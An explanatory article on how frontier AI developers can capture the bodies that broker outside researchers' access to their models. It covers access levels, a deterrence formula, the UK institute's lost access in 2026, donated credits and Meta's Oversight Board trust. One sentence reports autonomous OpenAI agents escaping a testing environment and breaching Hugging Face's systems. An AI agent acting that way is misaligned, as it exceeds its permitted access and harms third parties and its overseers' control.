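# Capture of AI model access brokers by frontier developers

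## What an access broker does and what counts as capture

An access broker is a body that arranges outside researchers' access to AI models developed by another organization. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and control access to them. University scientists, auditors and non-profit groups want to find out what those models can do and where they fail. The broker decides, or helps decide, who may study a model and on what terms.

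Capture is a persistent bias in a body's decisions towards the interests of the companies it should be independent of. The term comes from the study of government regulators that ended up serving the industries they supervised. Access brokers are vulnerable to capture because the models belong to the developers, and a broker has nothing to offer if the developers stop supplying access.

### Why researchers need a developer's permission

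Some companies publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone with enough hardware can run and inspect it. Outsiders mostly use the strongest models through hosted access instead, where the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. Every query passes through those servers, and the user needs an account that the company can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so their account doesn't show how common such suspensions were.

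The forum post *Model access for third-parties* reports that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not for sale at any price and that, to the author's knowledge, almost no outside safety groups had access to them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access developers grant into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers. It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the researcher's own data. White-box access opens all the activations and the gradients, which show how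 a change inside the model would change its output, and lets the researcher retrain the model towards a goal of their choosing. None of these levels requires the developer to hand over a copy of the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer much of the grey-box and white-box access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program queries another.

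Charnock and colleagues then pair each depth with an amount of background information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, including the make-up of the training data. They treat time separately, and practice falls furthest behind the stated norm on time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

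How much the depth of access matters depends on the research question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it had, and how large it was. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the internals. For catching a developer who had swapped the model's real answer for another one, the view of the internals was decisive. Both tests used small classifiers built for the purpose. A third test, on detecting lies, used four large language models, and the first step inside the model mattered most. So if a broker settles for black-box access on every researcher's behalf, researchers can still answer some questions almost as well but can hardly answer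 others at all.

### The proposal to hand over the decision

The modern idea of a broker grew out of complaints about favouritism. Longpre and colleagues gathered the experiences of people who test AI models and found a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its research programmes. People without connections might get no reply. The evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that a backlog could explain part of the pattern.

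As a remedy, they proposed in March 2024 that developers let trusted third parties, such as universities, government bodies or civil society organisations, authorise researchers. Each partner would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify an account. It would admit researchers from its own network and answer for any misuse traced to its keys. They also suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers, and letting it help choose the other partners.

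Parts of this idea were older. A Stanford group had proposed a review board for access requests in 2022, and for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) had interviewed AI researchers about what a dedicated "research API" should provide. *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen's August 2024 report for the Mozilla Foundation, went further. It argued that developers should not have the final say on who deserves privileged access, and that this might have to be required by law because some companies had been reluctant to work with the UK's institute.

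Longpre and colleagues were more accommodating. They wrote that developers would not have to give up control entirely, but that the scheme would be severely limited if companies picked only a handful of partners or left out the more critical organisations. Selecting partners this way is the earliest form of capture, and it happens before the broker starts operating.

### One request, from form to publication

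A hypothetical broker arranges access to the models of three developers. Developer A supplies 50% of that access, developer B 30% and developer C 20%. The broker's twenty staff handle 240 applications a year. The developers name three of its nine board members. The other six owe the developers nothing, so on paper the broker is independent.

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether developer A's newest model behaves differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Reading the model's answers will not settle this, so she asks for grey-box access to its activations.

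A researcher first fills in an application form. Longpre and colleagues sketched one for a related purpose, with fields for the investigators' names, proof of affiliation, the aims and timeline of the research, and any sensitive topics that would normally break the company's rules. The broker decides what to ask and who may apply. Developer A can influence the answers without changing the form by letting people know which subjects it prefers. Harrington and Vermeulen noticed that OpenAI and Cohere both described preferred research areas in their programmes, which may shape what people propose. If the broker passes the completed form to developer A, the developer's staff learn about a potentially embarrassing study before it has started.

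The broker's staff then vet the researcher, judging whether she is competent, whether she can keep sensitive material safe, and whether her question justifies the access. The effect of their approval depends on how far it binds the developer. Under the Stanford proposal, the board only made recommendations, and the developer could still approve, reject or defer. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms, is much stricter. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that under the Act a company may refuse only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information. If developer A can turn down an approved applicant without giving a reason, the example broker is an adviser, even if its founding documents call it something else.

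The researcher now needs a working connection. The broker may negotiate its depth, its duration and the number of queries, but developer A runs the servers. The think tank RUSI brought together evaluators, developers and security specialists to work out how outsiders could have safe access. The resulting framework, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), matches types of access against seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to access that lingers after a project ends, and lists controls for them. The developer alone is responsible for every technical control. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones, and an intermediary has no assigned part in any of them. (Google supported the project, though the authors state that the views are theirs.) Harrington and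 Vermeulen also point out that a research connection may serve a slightly different model from the one the public uses, and that a broker without technical staff would have trouble noticing.

Once the study is running, the broker mostly handles problems. The researcher may need two more weeks, a filter may block her prompts, or developer A may replace the model halfway through. The broker decides whether to argue her case to developer A, which can refuse. Goyal and colleagues describe how narrow the terms can become without a broker. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

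OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. This is pre-publication review, a developer's right to see, comment on, redact or approve a report before it appears. A short delay has good precedent in security research, where researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days so that the company can fix it. The broker decides whether the delay has a fixed end and who rules on disputed redactions. Developer A can prolong the delay and expand what is redacted.

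Then the researcher, or somebody like her, applies again. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that even an outside auditor who takes no money from a developer may have a reason to leave a problem unreported if the developer is free to refuse the next round of access. The broker is more exposed to this pressure than an auditor because it handles 240 applications a year and gets half of its access from developer A.

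### Bodies that do part of this work

Few organisations work solely as brokers, and most of those in this debate do only part of a broker's job. Developers' own research programmes carry out every step but are not independent of the developer. Government institutes negotiate access mainly for their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research use access, and would be a broker's customers.

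Shared research resources come closer to acting as access brokers. NAIRR already distributes credits that AI developers donate, but distributing credits for a commercial service is very different from negotiating access to the internals of an unreleased model. The closest working precedent in Longpre and colleagues is from social media, where the University of Michigan acted as the trusted intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data.

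US state legislatures have recently provided for another body related to the access broker, the independent verification organisation, which is licensed to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the new laws. California passed a framework in September 2026 for designating such organisations, but it does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Both verification organisations and auditors would need access to models, but neither law sets up a broker to arrange it.

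Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which exposes it to capture. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger role for evaluators. But the description is shared beyond evaluators. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, the organisers' summary of a May 2026 event that drew on work with developers as well as evaluators, called current approaches to access fragmented and largely dependent on private companies.

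Because there are few access brokers, there is little direct evidence about their capture. The evidence has to come from these neighbouring bodies and from older intermediaries in other industries, and it may not apply to brokers. For example, an evaluator that relies on developers' fees faces a kind of pressure that a publicly funded institute does not, though both may depend on the same developer for access to the model.

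### Telling capture from things that resemble it

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation and that the rules they get usually work in their favour. He reasoned that a company may gain or lose a lot from a single ruling and will spend heavily to influence it, while each member of the public loses too little to have much reason to resist. He listed control over who may enter a market among the favours industries seek.

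Much of this fits a broker. Developers are few and have a lot at stake in what researchers publish, whereas each researcher has one application and little time to fight over it. But Stigler's regulators held the state's power to compel, which industry wanted to acquire, and a broker has no such power unless a law supplies it. A regulator that angers an industry keeps its statutory powers, while the example broker may lose half of its access if it angers developer A.

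*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people diagnose capture far too easily. Anyone alleging it should state what the public interest required and be ready to defend that view, show that decisions repeatedly moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and give evidence that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off without the captured body, from weak capture, where the body still does some good but less than it should.

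Intent is the hardest requirement to apply to a broker. Requiring it guards against seeing a plot behind every decision that happens to suit a company, but it also excludes cognitive capture, in which staff sincerely come to see matters as the companies do, without pressure or payment. A sensible approach is to keep the requirements of persistence and direction, and to treat intent as something that strengthens the case and affects the remedy, since a threatening letter calls for a different response than a shared way of thinking.

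Three innocent explanations can produce the same decisions as capture. One is honest cooperation. A broker that warns a developer about a dangerous flaw before publication helps the developer and everyone else. Cooperation that never goes against the developer's interests would be evidence against this explanation. The discussion beneath *Model access for third-parties* includes a borderline case. One commenter thought METR had a good reason to keep quiet about any special access, because developers do not want other groups badgering them for the same, and outsiders currently rely on developers' goodwill. Another could not see why safety groups should make the companies' arguments for them. (METR has disclosed such access at least once, for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.) Outsiders cannot distinguish prudence from deference in a single case, but they might be able to over several,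 if in some of them the organization told the developer something unwelcome and did not back down.

Justified secrecy is another explanation, and often a good one. Charnock and colleagues note that even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that leaked findings from tests of its safeguards could help an attacker. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. But they think that precautions such as accounts that expire automatically, API access and document rooms on the company's premises can probably deal with most of these problems. If developer A refuses on security grounds to give our researcher the activations she requested, the broker can ask which risk it has in mind and offer a precaution against it. A developer with a real security worry will usually engage with the offer or explain what is wrong with it. One that keeps refusing but changes its reason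 probably has some other worry. The broker can also check whether friendlier researchers received the same access under the same precautions.

Incompetence, unlike capture, should delay applications at about the same rate whether or not their findings could embarrass a developer. Suppose the example broker badly delays 60 of its 240 applications in a year, and 80 of the 240 could produce embarrassing findings. Those 80 are a third of the total, so an ordinary backlog should include about 20 of them. If 45 of the 60 delayed applications come from that group, chance is not a believable explanation, but the gap still isn't proof of capture. Critical studies may ask for deeper access, which takes longer to arrange, so the fair comparison is between applications for the same level of access. If the gap remains in that comparison, the broker has to explain it.

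Statistics are useful only when there are enough cases. Perhaps six of the 240 applications will ask for white-box access to an unreleased model, and these may matter more than all the rest. If the broker turns down three of the six, the reason won't be clear from the statistics. For decisions like these, the evidence has to be the broker's reasons, written down at the time. Kalkar and colleagues recommend something close to this for verification bodies. A plan recorded before testing begins would state what information the evaluator needs, and every later change would need a documented justification. If a broker kept such a file on each request, an outsider could see whether the scope of a study shrank, at whose request, and on what grounds.

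## Finding out who can withdraw access

The first thing to check about a broker is what it would lose if a supplier cut it off. This requires a list of every model, every batch of credits (prepaid allowances for using a hosted model) and every data feed, such as incident records or details of a model's training. For each item, the list should show who can end the supply, how much notice they must give, which reasons entitle them to end it, and whether the arrangement covers the developer's next model.

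Researchers mostly want the newest model, so an agreement that names a particular model can become nearly worthless when a newer one is released, even if nobody breaks the agreement. More than one party can often end the supply. The developer signs the agreement, but a cloud company may host the model, and a government may be able to instruct them both. For the activations that our researcher wants from developer A, an honest entry might read "Developer A, its cloud host or its government can end access with 30 days' notice, for any reason or none. The next model is not included." If a broker's list is full of entries like this, its independence depends on the continued permission of others.

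### How dependence silences a broker without a threat

Suppose the researcher finds that developer A's newest model does behave better when it recognises a test, and the broker has to decide whether to back publication. Let G be what the report is worth to the broker, and V what a year of access is worth. The broker cares less about later years. Next year's access counts d times as much as this year's, the year after that d² times, and so on, which adds up to d/(1−d) years' worth. If publishing brings a probability q of losing the access, the expected loss is q·d·V/(1−d), and publishing pays when

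G > q·d·V/(1−d)

If G and V are 1 and d is 0.8, all future access is worth four times one year's. A broker with a single supplier then does better to withhold the report once q exceeds 0.25. Developer A provides half of the example broker's access, so the broker would lose access worth 2 instead of 4, and it does better to withhold the report only once q exceeds 0.5. For developer B, which provides 30%, the threshold is 0.83. Developer C provides 20%, so even if C were certain to withdraw access, the broker would lose only 0.8, which is less than the report is worth, and C therefore cannot deter publication.

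Nobody in this calculation makes a threat, and developer A doesn't need to know that the report exists, so an investigator would find no proof of intent. The broker estimates q itself, perhaps from a rumour about another organisation or a renewal that took longer than usual.

The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured G or q for a real broker, but the formula shows how each factor affects deterrence. Minor findings are the easiest to suppress. If the report is worth only 0.3, developer A deters it once q passes 0.15, and even developer C can deter it. A broker that plans for the long term is also easier to silence than one that expects to close soon. With d at 0.9, future access is worth nine years of access instead of four, and the threshold for developer A falls from 0.5 to 0.22.

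A notice period helps because it postpones the broker's loss of access. The table shows the value of q above which the broker would keep quiet, assuming that G and V are 1, d is 0.8, and the developer must keep supplying access of the same value until the notice period ends.

| Supplier | No notice | One year's notice | Three years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole supplier | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
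| Developer A (50%) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Developer B (30%) | 0.83 | never | never |
| Developer C (20%) | never | never | never |

The broker should work out these shares separately for each kind of access, because overall shares can mislead. If only developer A lets outsiders see activations, it is the sole supplier for research that needs them, whatever its overall share, and the first row applies.

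The formula also omits several factors. Cutting off a critic may damage a developer's reputation, which would lower q. The other two developers might grow wary of a broker that embarrassed the first, which would put the example broker in nearly the same position as one with a single supplier. People might find out that the broker had buried a report, which would increase the broker's losses from staying silent. G also covers only the report's value to the broker, which could be far below its value to the public.

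### What evaluators report

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make the same argument without the arithmetic, taking it from Meredith Whittaker's 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*. On their reading, researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their future access, even where nobody censors them. This is structural capture, which differs from cognitive capture in that the researchers may know what they are leaving out.

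People at evaluation organisations recognise the pressure. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan observed that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and concluded that "you have to stay on their good side." Other testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks before a release, and that several groups often shared one connection with a cap on its use. Chan attributed these shortages to the voluntary arrangement. His opinion is informed, but it doesn't establish that any evaluator gave in to the pressure.

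The shortages suggest that the list should also include ways a developer can make access worse without ending it, such as shortening the test or lowering the cap. In the formula, a 60% chance of losing half the value of access deters a broker as much as a 30% chance of losing all of it, and outsiders are much less likely to notice a partial loss.

In 2024 most evaluators had little access to lose. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, in the first half of 2023, but seems to have had no special access for about a year afterwards. Shortly before the 2024 UK election, Computer Weekly wrote that MPs were concerned by reports that some developers had not let the government's AI institute test their models. The institute had completed 30 assessments by 2025, which suggests that access then improved a good deal.

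### The UK institute's lost access in September 2026

All that testing rested on the companies' goodwill, because the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). On 9 September 2026, Kelly reported that Anthropic had for the first time left the institute out of its pre-release testing (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute would not get these models to test either, according to reports covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

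Politico reported on 24 September that the decision had come from the White House, which had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. If that was the policy, it had not previously kept the institute from testing Anthropic's models before release. The administration had already been controlling access in other ways. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described it dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic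 and OpenAI.

The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed the Telegraph's report of 11 October that developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, though they were not required to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the first report about Mythos 5.1, it took at least 32 days. By then the models launched on 22 September were already public, so the institute could no longer test them before release.

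This was dependence, and it would be a mistake to call it capture by developers. The companies went along with a request from their own government, and nothing in these reports suggests that they had sought it or that the institute's judgements moved in their favour. A loss unconnected to anything the institute published also gives it no reason to publish less. It may even do the opposite. If the example broker faced a one-in-five chance each year of losing all its access for unrelated reasons, the effective value of d would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, and developer A could no longer deter the report at all, because there would be less future access to protect. (The broker would be in a bad way for other reasons.)

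The episode shows that the name on the contract is not enough to identify who can withdraw access. In July a committee of MPs had warned that foreign powers could remove UK scientists' access to key technologies, as reported in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). In November another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). But the committee also acknowledged that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models, so an order from one country might override a legal right to access in another.

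### Donated credits

Some gifts to the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) come with conditions. According to FedScoop, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in model credits when the pilot began, for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. It also pledged up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic's offer covered ten researchers. Microsoft promised $20 million in computing credits and NVIDIA $30 million in support. A donor's restrictions are not always self-serving, since OpenAI directed its credits towards research that could embarrass it, but OpenAI still chose the subjects and set the limit.

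A researcher who needs a closed frontier model through the NAIRR Pilot has few donors to choose from. September slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) list four model services, and only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, are frontier developers. No single donor seems to dominate the pilot as a whole. Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* reports 28 industry partners and nearly 600 projects.

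The same slides list the cloud services of Amazon, Google and NVIDIA under the heading "On Pause". The credits may simply have run out, and Government Technology later described Amazon's service as available. But anyone who had planned a project around one of these services would have had to look elsewhere. Researchers' awards also end after twelve months, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page. None of this is evidence that a donor influenced a finding.

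The programme is becoming more permanent. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs it, launched an operations centre in September 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). But the company commitments that NSF lists date from the pilot phase. The new centre doesn't extend them, and each donor needs a new entry on the list.

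### The PAAI study

Adan and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to record who controls what in AI evaluation. Their framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which is control over what a test measures and how it is scored, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test runs on. Access covers the terms on which these resources are supplied, and adequacy is whether they suit the evaluation's purpose. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish and continue their work without a supplier's approval.

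The researchers searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, examined 47 candidates in detail and kept twelve. Three researchers separately coded every project from public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They treated a resource as the evaluator's own if no provider could withdraw it at will during the funded period. A philanthropic grant met this definition, while a company's credits gave only partial control.

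In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design, while Africans contributed work such as data, annotation or test questions. In five, Africans led the design but controlled none of the infrastructure. One of these was Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages. Its creators ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. In the remaining three, Africans had at least partial control of both, and the researchers rated two of these projects as highly independent.

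Adan and colleagues stress that control of design alone never raised independence above "partial". They concede that their definitions build in some of the link between infrastructure and independence, but the definitions build in more of it than they concede. Their coding rules define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a project in that position could hardly have scored higher. The study is better read as a record of how common such dependence was among the projects they found. They did not measure whether it changed anyone's findings.

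The two highly independent projects also offer only a limited alternative to relying on frontier developers. Sunbird AI in Uganda trained and tested its own speech recognition models on grant-funded hardware, and South African universities adapted existing language models on their own computers and paid cloud services. Neither needed a frontier developer's permission, but none of the twelve projects documented the access people would want a broker for, which is access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one.

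To see whether the pattern was limited to Africa, the researchers also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own platform. The automated scoring agreed least with human reviewers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

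At least the first two exercises used models with published weights, so access depended on the institutes in charge and not on a developer. Access could depend on a broker in the same way, so a researcher deciding whether to rely on one should count the broker among those who can withdraw access.

The study's survey of the terms that access programmes had published as of December 2025 is perhaps its most useful part for anyone filling in that list. None of the programmes offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI's researcher programme did not disclose how long access lasted and left renewal to the company's discretion, while Anthropic's required a new application for each project. None of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers could publish. A broker that passed on such terms unchanged would have to leave several answers blank. A blank should count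 as "at any time, for any reason" until the developer agrees to something better in writing.

### Why a developer might hesitate to cut off a critic

Developers need credible outsiders too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests. A company that shuts out such testers loses that help, and it also loses outsiders who can vouch for its models. An evaluator's praise carries little weight if people know that criticism would have ended the relationship, so a developer that wants credible praise has to accept some unwelcome reports.

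This is a serious reply to the argument about silence, and the formula partly supports it. The example broker would suppress an important report about developer A only if it thought it was more likely than not to lose access. That seems too pessimistic an estimate of the chance that developer A would publicly cut off access right after a critical report.

The reply is weaker for minor findings, where a 15% chance is enough. It also assumes that people can see the punishment. A developer that lets a project-based arrangement lapse, or offers four days of testing where it used to offer three weeks, hardly damages its reputation, because nobody outside can tell whether it is punishing the broker or is just busy. The developer also needs some credible outsider, but not necessarily the one that criticised it. If it can replace a demanding broker with an easier one and keep most of the public's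 trust, its need for outsiders does little to protect the demanding broker.

A broker can test how far a developer accepts this reasoning by asking it to explain in writing any decision to end, not renew or reduce access, and to let the broker publish the explanation with sensitive details removed. A developer that intends to keep its critics loses very little by agreeing. Past behaviour is better evidence. If developer A renewed access on the same terms after a report it disliked, the broker has good reason to estimate a low q. A new broker has no such history, so it should ask for a commitment to written explanations and a long notice period before it opens, while developer A still wants its name on the announcement.

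## Protecting a broker's money from its funder with an irrevocable trust

If developers pay the salaries of a broker's twenty staff, they can withdraw its money as well as its access to models, which gives the broker another reason to keep quiet. One remedy is for the funder to put several years' funding into an irrevocable trust. Trustees then hold the money for a stated purpose, and the funder cannot cancel the trust and take the money back.

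The best-documented example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. The Board is not an access broker, but its history is a fair test of what a trust can protect, because Meta alone pays for it, supplies much of the information it works from and would often prefer a different ruling.

### Who controls the trust

Meta, then called Facebook, was the settlor of the Oversight Board's trust, meaning it created the trust and put in the first money. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) is dated 16 October 2019, and Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) shows that an operating company followed a day later. The trust owns the company, which administers the board.

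A corporate trustee, which must be a bank or trust company, holds the money, and up to six individual trustees decide when it should pay the operating company. Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), the individual trustees are automatically managers of that company, so the same people release the money and oversee how the company spends it. They do not need Meta's consent for these payments, which is probably the agreement's strongest protection.

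Making the trust irrevocable protects the money Meta has already paid in, but doesn't guarantee more. Meta cannot dissolve the trust, and it gives up its interest in whatever it pays in. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, so Meta would not get a refund by making the board's work impossible. But nobody has to add money, except that Meta must cover the managers' insurance premiums if the trust can't. The trustees may recommend more funding, but Meta can refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion". Meta also receives the trust's financial statements every month, for its own accounts, so it knows roughly how long the money will last.

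Meta appoints the individual trustees and picks their chair. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can make any trustee resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of a term or the opening months of a renewed one. The published text gives the length of this second window as "sixtwelve (612)" months, apparently an unfinished edit from six to twelve. If twelve is right, Meta can dismiss a trustee during half of every three-year term. Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) let the company demote the chair only for breaking the rules of the role, and only with the corporate trustee's consent. Meta no longer needs a reason, but most of the other individual trustees must agree.

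Several of Meta's other powers would worry a broker more. Meta must approve the trust's investment plan, any amendment to the trust agreement or the board's charter, and any transfer to another trust. It can also demand any of the trust's assets in exchange for other property of equal value. This clause exists for tax reasons, and the trustees check the valuation, but they have no stated right to refuse a fair swap just because they would prefer cash. The trustees also need Meta's consent to form a new company, so Meta could stop the board from leaving to work for another online platform, even though the trust's purpose allows such work. The trustees could avoid this only if they could fit the work into the existing company, whose agreement they can amend themselves.

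The charter omits most of this. It promises an "independent, irrevocable trust", but the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) rank the charter third among the governing documents, behind the trust agreement and the company's agreement. Delaware law also gives a settlor great freedom in writing such a trust. The agreement can change trustees' usual legal duties, and in some cases remove them, where the trust's purpose requires it (Business Law Today, 2019). A researcher or funder judging a broker should therefore ask for the trust agreement.

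### How long the money lasts

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019. In July 2022 the board announced another $150 million from Meta, which Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described as a three-year commitment. Another $30 million in 2024 was enough to fund the board through 2027, according to the board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025).

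In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. The following month, it agreed to another contribution to fund the board through 2028. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) said that Meta had not disclosed the amount. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put it at $13 million, citing Reuters.

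At an illustrative $30 million a year, the original $130 million would have lasted four years and four months. This kind of trust protects a broker less as the money runs down. The trustees can ignore whether the funder is pleased with them in the first year, but by the fourth they need to know whether it will renew its funding.

The board's real spending seems to have been higher than that. If Meta paid everything it announced before 2026, the trust received $310 million to last until the end of 2027. Over eight years from the start of 2020, that comes to nearly $39 million a year, not counting investment income. At that rate, the original sum would have lasted about three years and four months. The latest $13 million is only a third of an average year's spending, so the board must shrink by 2028, or sooner if it is to save money.

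Platformer does not explain how Meta cut the funding of a board whose money sits in an irrevocable trust. Meta may have been paying part of its commitments in instalments, which a trust can't protect until they arrive. But Meta would not have needed to touch the trust, because trustees who expect no more money after a certain date have to make what they hold last longer, so they start cutting spending straight away. Platformer's sources said that staff were bracing for another round of layoffs.

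### What the board did with its independence

The Oversight Board criticised Meta repeatedly in 2026, which suggests that worry about money had not silenced it. In September it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, *Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, 2026). It also overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a British local politician (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). In October it criticised the company over a series of errors involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026).

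This is good evidence that the board could still criticise its funder. But Meta had committed the new money in May, so the board had two years of funding ahead of it when it made the autumn rulings. They are weaker evidence of how it behaves while it is asking for more.

The number of rulings is a poor guide to the Oversight Board's influence. In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, all of which bound Meta. But 31 of those were summary decisions, which the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines as cases where Meta changed its mind after the board had selected the post for review. These decisions corrected mistakes that Meta had already conceded.

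Recommendations on Meta's general rules matter more, but Meta only has to respond to them. By the board's count, 74% of the 317 recommendations it had made since 2021 were implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, things the company already did. MediaPost wrote that Meta "implemented about 75% of them", which credits Meta with more than the board did. Many recommendations can be in progress at once. Of the 89 listed in the appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025, 21 were complete, 49 were in progress and 17 were long-term work, and Meta planned no further updates on the other two. The 21 out of 89 is not an overall success rate, because the report covers 326 recommendations and the appendix presumably leaves out those Meta had closed earlier.

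Some recommendations did change what people could post. Meta used to remove many posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", when it referred to people the company had designated as dangerous. After Meta relaxed the rule on the board's advice, the daily number of posts that used the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, according to the board's data team. The team compared the months before and after the change, so news from the Middle East could explain some of the increase.

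Money does little to help the Oversight Board get information. In October 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Facebook had not mentioned the system when it asked the board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension. Access has improved since then, and the board says that in 2024 it received its most detailed data yet on the effects of its recommendations, though Meta still supplied much of it.

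Meta also chooses when to ask the board for advice. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the board called "disappointing". In January 2025 it overhauled its content rules without first consulting the board. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. The board responded with 17 recommendations in April, after the new rules had taken effect. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta later asked the board about expanding Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, to other countries. It had already launched the system in the United States.

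### The arguments for and against the board

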